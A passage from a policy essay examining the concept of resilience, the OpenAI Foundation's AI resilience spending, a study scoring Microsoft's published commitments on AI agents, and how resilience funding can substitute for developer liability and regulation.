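This is good evidence that residents bore losses they hadn't caused and that poorer owners did worse, but much weaker evidence against the concept of resilience. Road Home opened in 2006, before the 2007 strategy, and a formula based on house prices would have been just as unfair if nobody had used the word "resilience".

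### Replies to the critics

Defenders can reply that ecological resilience never meant restoring the old order. Lindseth explains in *The Pre-History of Resilience in Ecological Research* that Holling's approach lets ecologists recognize systems that survive disturbances, "if often in different forms". Later work made transformability part of the theory. This is a good answer to the charge that the theory is conservative, but it does not show that officials apply the theory this way. It also doesn't address the complaint about New Orleans, which concerned who controlled the transformation and who lost their homes.

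Resilience policy also varies in practice, as Joseph's focus on the Anglo-Saxon version implies. Walker and Cooper contrast the European Commission's precautionary approach with the American one, but warn against dividing the two neatly along national lines. A criticism of one country's policy may therefore not apply to another's.

The most practical reply is that people in danger need protection now, whoever caused the danger. Diprose (2014), in *Resilience is futile*, reports that a friend who campaigned on fuel poverty defended resilience for this reason. Diprose worries that resilience also encourages people to tolerate insecurity and postpone more radical demands. Researchers could test this by checking whether households that receive help with insulation become less likely to campaign for lower energy prices. They might become more likely to, because people who are warm and well are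 better able to campaign.

According to *The Evolution of Resilience*, pessimistic criticism has not slowed the spread of resilience and has only widened the gap between critical theory and policy. It may be more useful to ask who funds each programme, who makes the decisions, and who bears the losses that remain.

### The OpenAI Foundation's money

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, has made AI resilience one of its main programmes. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) announced $25 billion for two areas, health and AI resilience. A footnote in Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI*, published around the start of June 2026, confirms this. Neither document divides the money between the two areas or gives a deadline for spending it. Press reports can exaggerate the programme's size. Woollaston, for example, reports that the Foundation has committed the $25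 billion to societal resilience.

The sums closer to being spent are much smaller. In June the Foundation was finalizing more than $130 million in resilience grants, about 0.5 per cent of $25 billion. Mahajan and Trefethen's *Public Data for Health* (2026) announced more than $125 million for health datasets alone. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that the Foundation disbursed only about $7.6 million in 2024. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) reports a separate $1 billion commitment from the company.

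The Foundation's money depends on OpenAI's success. In March 2026 its 26 per cent stake in the company was worth around $130 billion. A rule that reduced OpenAI's value by 1 per cent would cost the Foundation about $1.3 billion, more than the $1 billion minimum it planned to spend on all its programmes over the following year. This gives it a financial reason to help hospitals prepare rather than restrain OpenAI. But the Foundation also controls OpenAI, so unlike other charities, it has the power to restrain an AI developer.

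OpenAI insiders make many of the decisions. Bret Taylor chairs the boards of both the Foundation and the company, and Wojciech Zaremba, who heads the resilience programme, co-founded OpenAI. An advisory commission that includes the labour activist Dolores Huerta gives outsiders some influence. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announces $50 million for 163 non-profits, an average of about $307,000 each. The recipients can use any AI tool or none, which resembles resourcefulness, although MacKinnon and Derickson would probably object that a local newspaper or food bank still has no say in how OpenAI builds its models.

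The programme does include some work at the source of the risk. One of its four areas is the safety of AI models, which Zaremba wants independent institutions to evaluate. The others are biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people. Zaremba compares AI to fire and electricity, which societies made safer with building codes and testing bodies as well as fire brigades. But when he lists what society will need for AI, he names independent research, public infrastructure, industry coordination and new fields of expertise, and leaves out law and liability.

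The News International's *Sam Altman announces $1 billion plan to tackle global challenges* reports that OpenAI's chief executive sees a need to move beyond conventional safety frameworks towards a "resilience-style approach". Moving beyond those frameworks could mean adding to them or abandoning them. A grant also does not entitle people harmed by a model to compensation.

### Scoring a company's contribution

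In *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (August 2026), Simons, Saeri and colleagues adapted the country framework that Gandhi and colleagues had tried on Australia. Their version assesses how a company that sells AI agents affects everyone else's resilience. They tried it on Microsoft, searching 21 of its public documents for 306 keywords and keeping 142 relevant excerpts.

| Capacity | What the indicators cover | What Microsoft's documents contained |
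|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability (4 indicators) | How widely the agents are used, how freely they act, whether the company presents them as workers, and limits on use | Plans for wide adoption of "digital workers"; many of the riskiest uses lead to internal review, not a ban |
| Coping (4) | Stopping agents, recording what they do, human review, and repairing harm | Detailed records, but no commitment to emergency shutdown or to compensating victims |
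| Adaptive (6) | Agents' identities, incident reports, rewards for finding flaws, risk thresholds, and testing inside and outside the company | Thorough testing and identity controls, but few incident reports |
| Transformative (2) | Defensive tools for others, and controls for customers | Many security products and customer controls |

Simons and colleagues found that coverage was strongest where resilience also helps Microsoft sell products and weakest where a commitment could cost it money. They also found that Microsoft's guidance passes responsibility for safe use to customers. For example, a customer who builds an agent that people can use without logging in gets a warning.

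The framework measures only what Microsoft has published, so it can miss unpublished safeguards and count published ones that do not work. A study of one company also cannot show how the industry behaves, though Simons and colleagues expect companies with similar incentives to have similar gaps. They have not yet tested whether other researchers would classify the excerpts the same way, or whether companies that do well on the indicators have fewer accidents.

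Counting matches would be a poor way to score companies. Risk thresholds had the most matches, 25, yet Microsoft does not rule out deploying a model in its highest risk tier, which includes models that could fully automate AI research. Error remediation had 15 matches, but "remediation" usually meant fixing software, not compensating people. Simons and colleagues' results on stopping agents are also inconsistent. They write that the documents did not discuss rapid intervention, but they list a Microsoft tool that detects and stops risky actions.

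Simons and colleagues acknowledge the objection that resilience can make technology seem inevitable and push responsibility downstream. Their framework partly answers it by examining the company instead of its customers. But none of the 16 indicators measures what customers spend to use agents safely or lose when agents fail. To find out who bears the residual losses, a researcher would need hospitals' staff records, their contracts with suppliers, and a list of who paid after each incident.

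### When resilience replaces regulation

Bernardi and colleagues want societies to adapt to AI while keeping controls on developers, and there is a good case for doing both. Regulation will miss some dangers, and a court can award compensation only after harm has happened. Simons and colleagues cite the 2026 International AI Safety Report's argument that each organization invests too little in resilience because the benefits spread so widely. This is a reason for public funding. Preparation can also support regulation, for instance when a hospital's drill exposes a fault that the supplier then has to fix.

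However, preparation can weaken the pressure on developers to fix flaws, even where the law holds them liable. Suppose a flaw in an AI service would cost hospitals $100 million a year, and the developer could fix it for $30 million a year. If it doesn't, the hospitals will spend $20 million on backups because their patients cannot wait for a court ruling. The backups will reduce the losses to $25 million.

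| What the developer must pay if it leaves the flaw | Developer's cheapest choice | Cost to developer | Cost to hospitals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Leave the flaw | $0 | $45 million | $45 million |
| The remaining losses | Leave the flaw | $25 million | $20 million | $45 million |
| The remaining losses and the backups | Fix the flaw | $30 million | $0 | $30 million |

If the hospitals had not prepared, the developer would have faced losses of $100 million and fixed the flaw. By preparing at their own expense, the hospitals made it cheaper for the developer to leave the flaw in place. Going without the backups would endanger patients, so the answer is to charge the developer for them too. If the fix cost $60 million instead, the backups would be the better investment, and the only question would be who should pay for them.

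Real cases are harder to settle. Hospitals need backups for many kinds of failure, so a court would struggle to assign the cost of those backups to one supplier. When a criminal misuses an open-weight model, nobody may be able to identify the model. A levy on all large developers might be fairer than a lawsuit, but it would give each developer less reason to be careful than liability for its own flaws would.

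Resilience is most likely to substitute for regulation when the developer could have prevented the harm cheaply, when the people exposed pay for their own protection, and when companies offer voluntary grants as a reason to avoid legal duties. Simons and colleagues note that technology companies already use the word both to promote their philanthropy and to argue against regulation. A government could check for this substitution by publishing, alongside its resilience budget, how much liability suppliers accept in their contracts with schools and hospitals. If the budget rose each year while suppliers accepted less liability, the public would be paying to cover the suppliers' risks.
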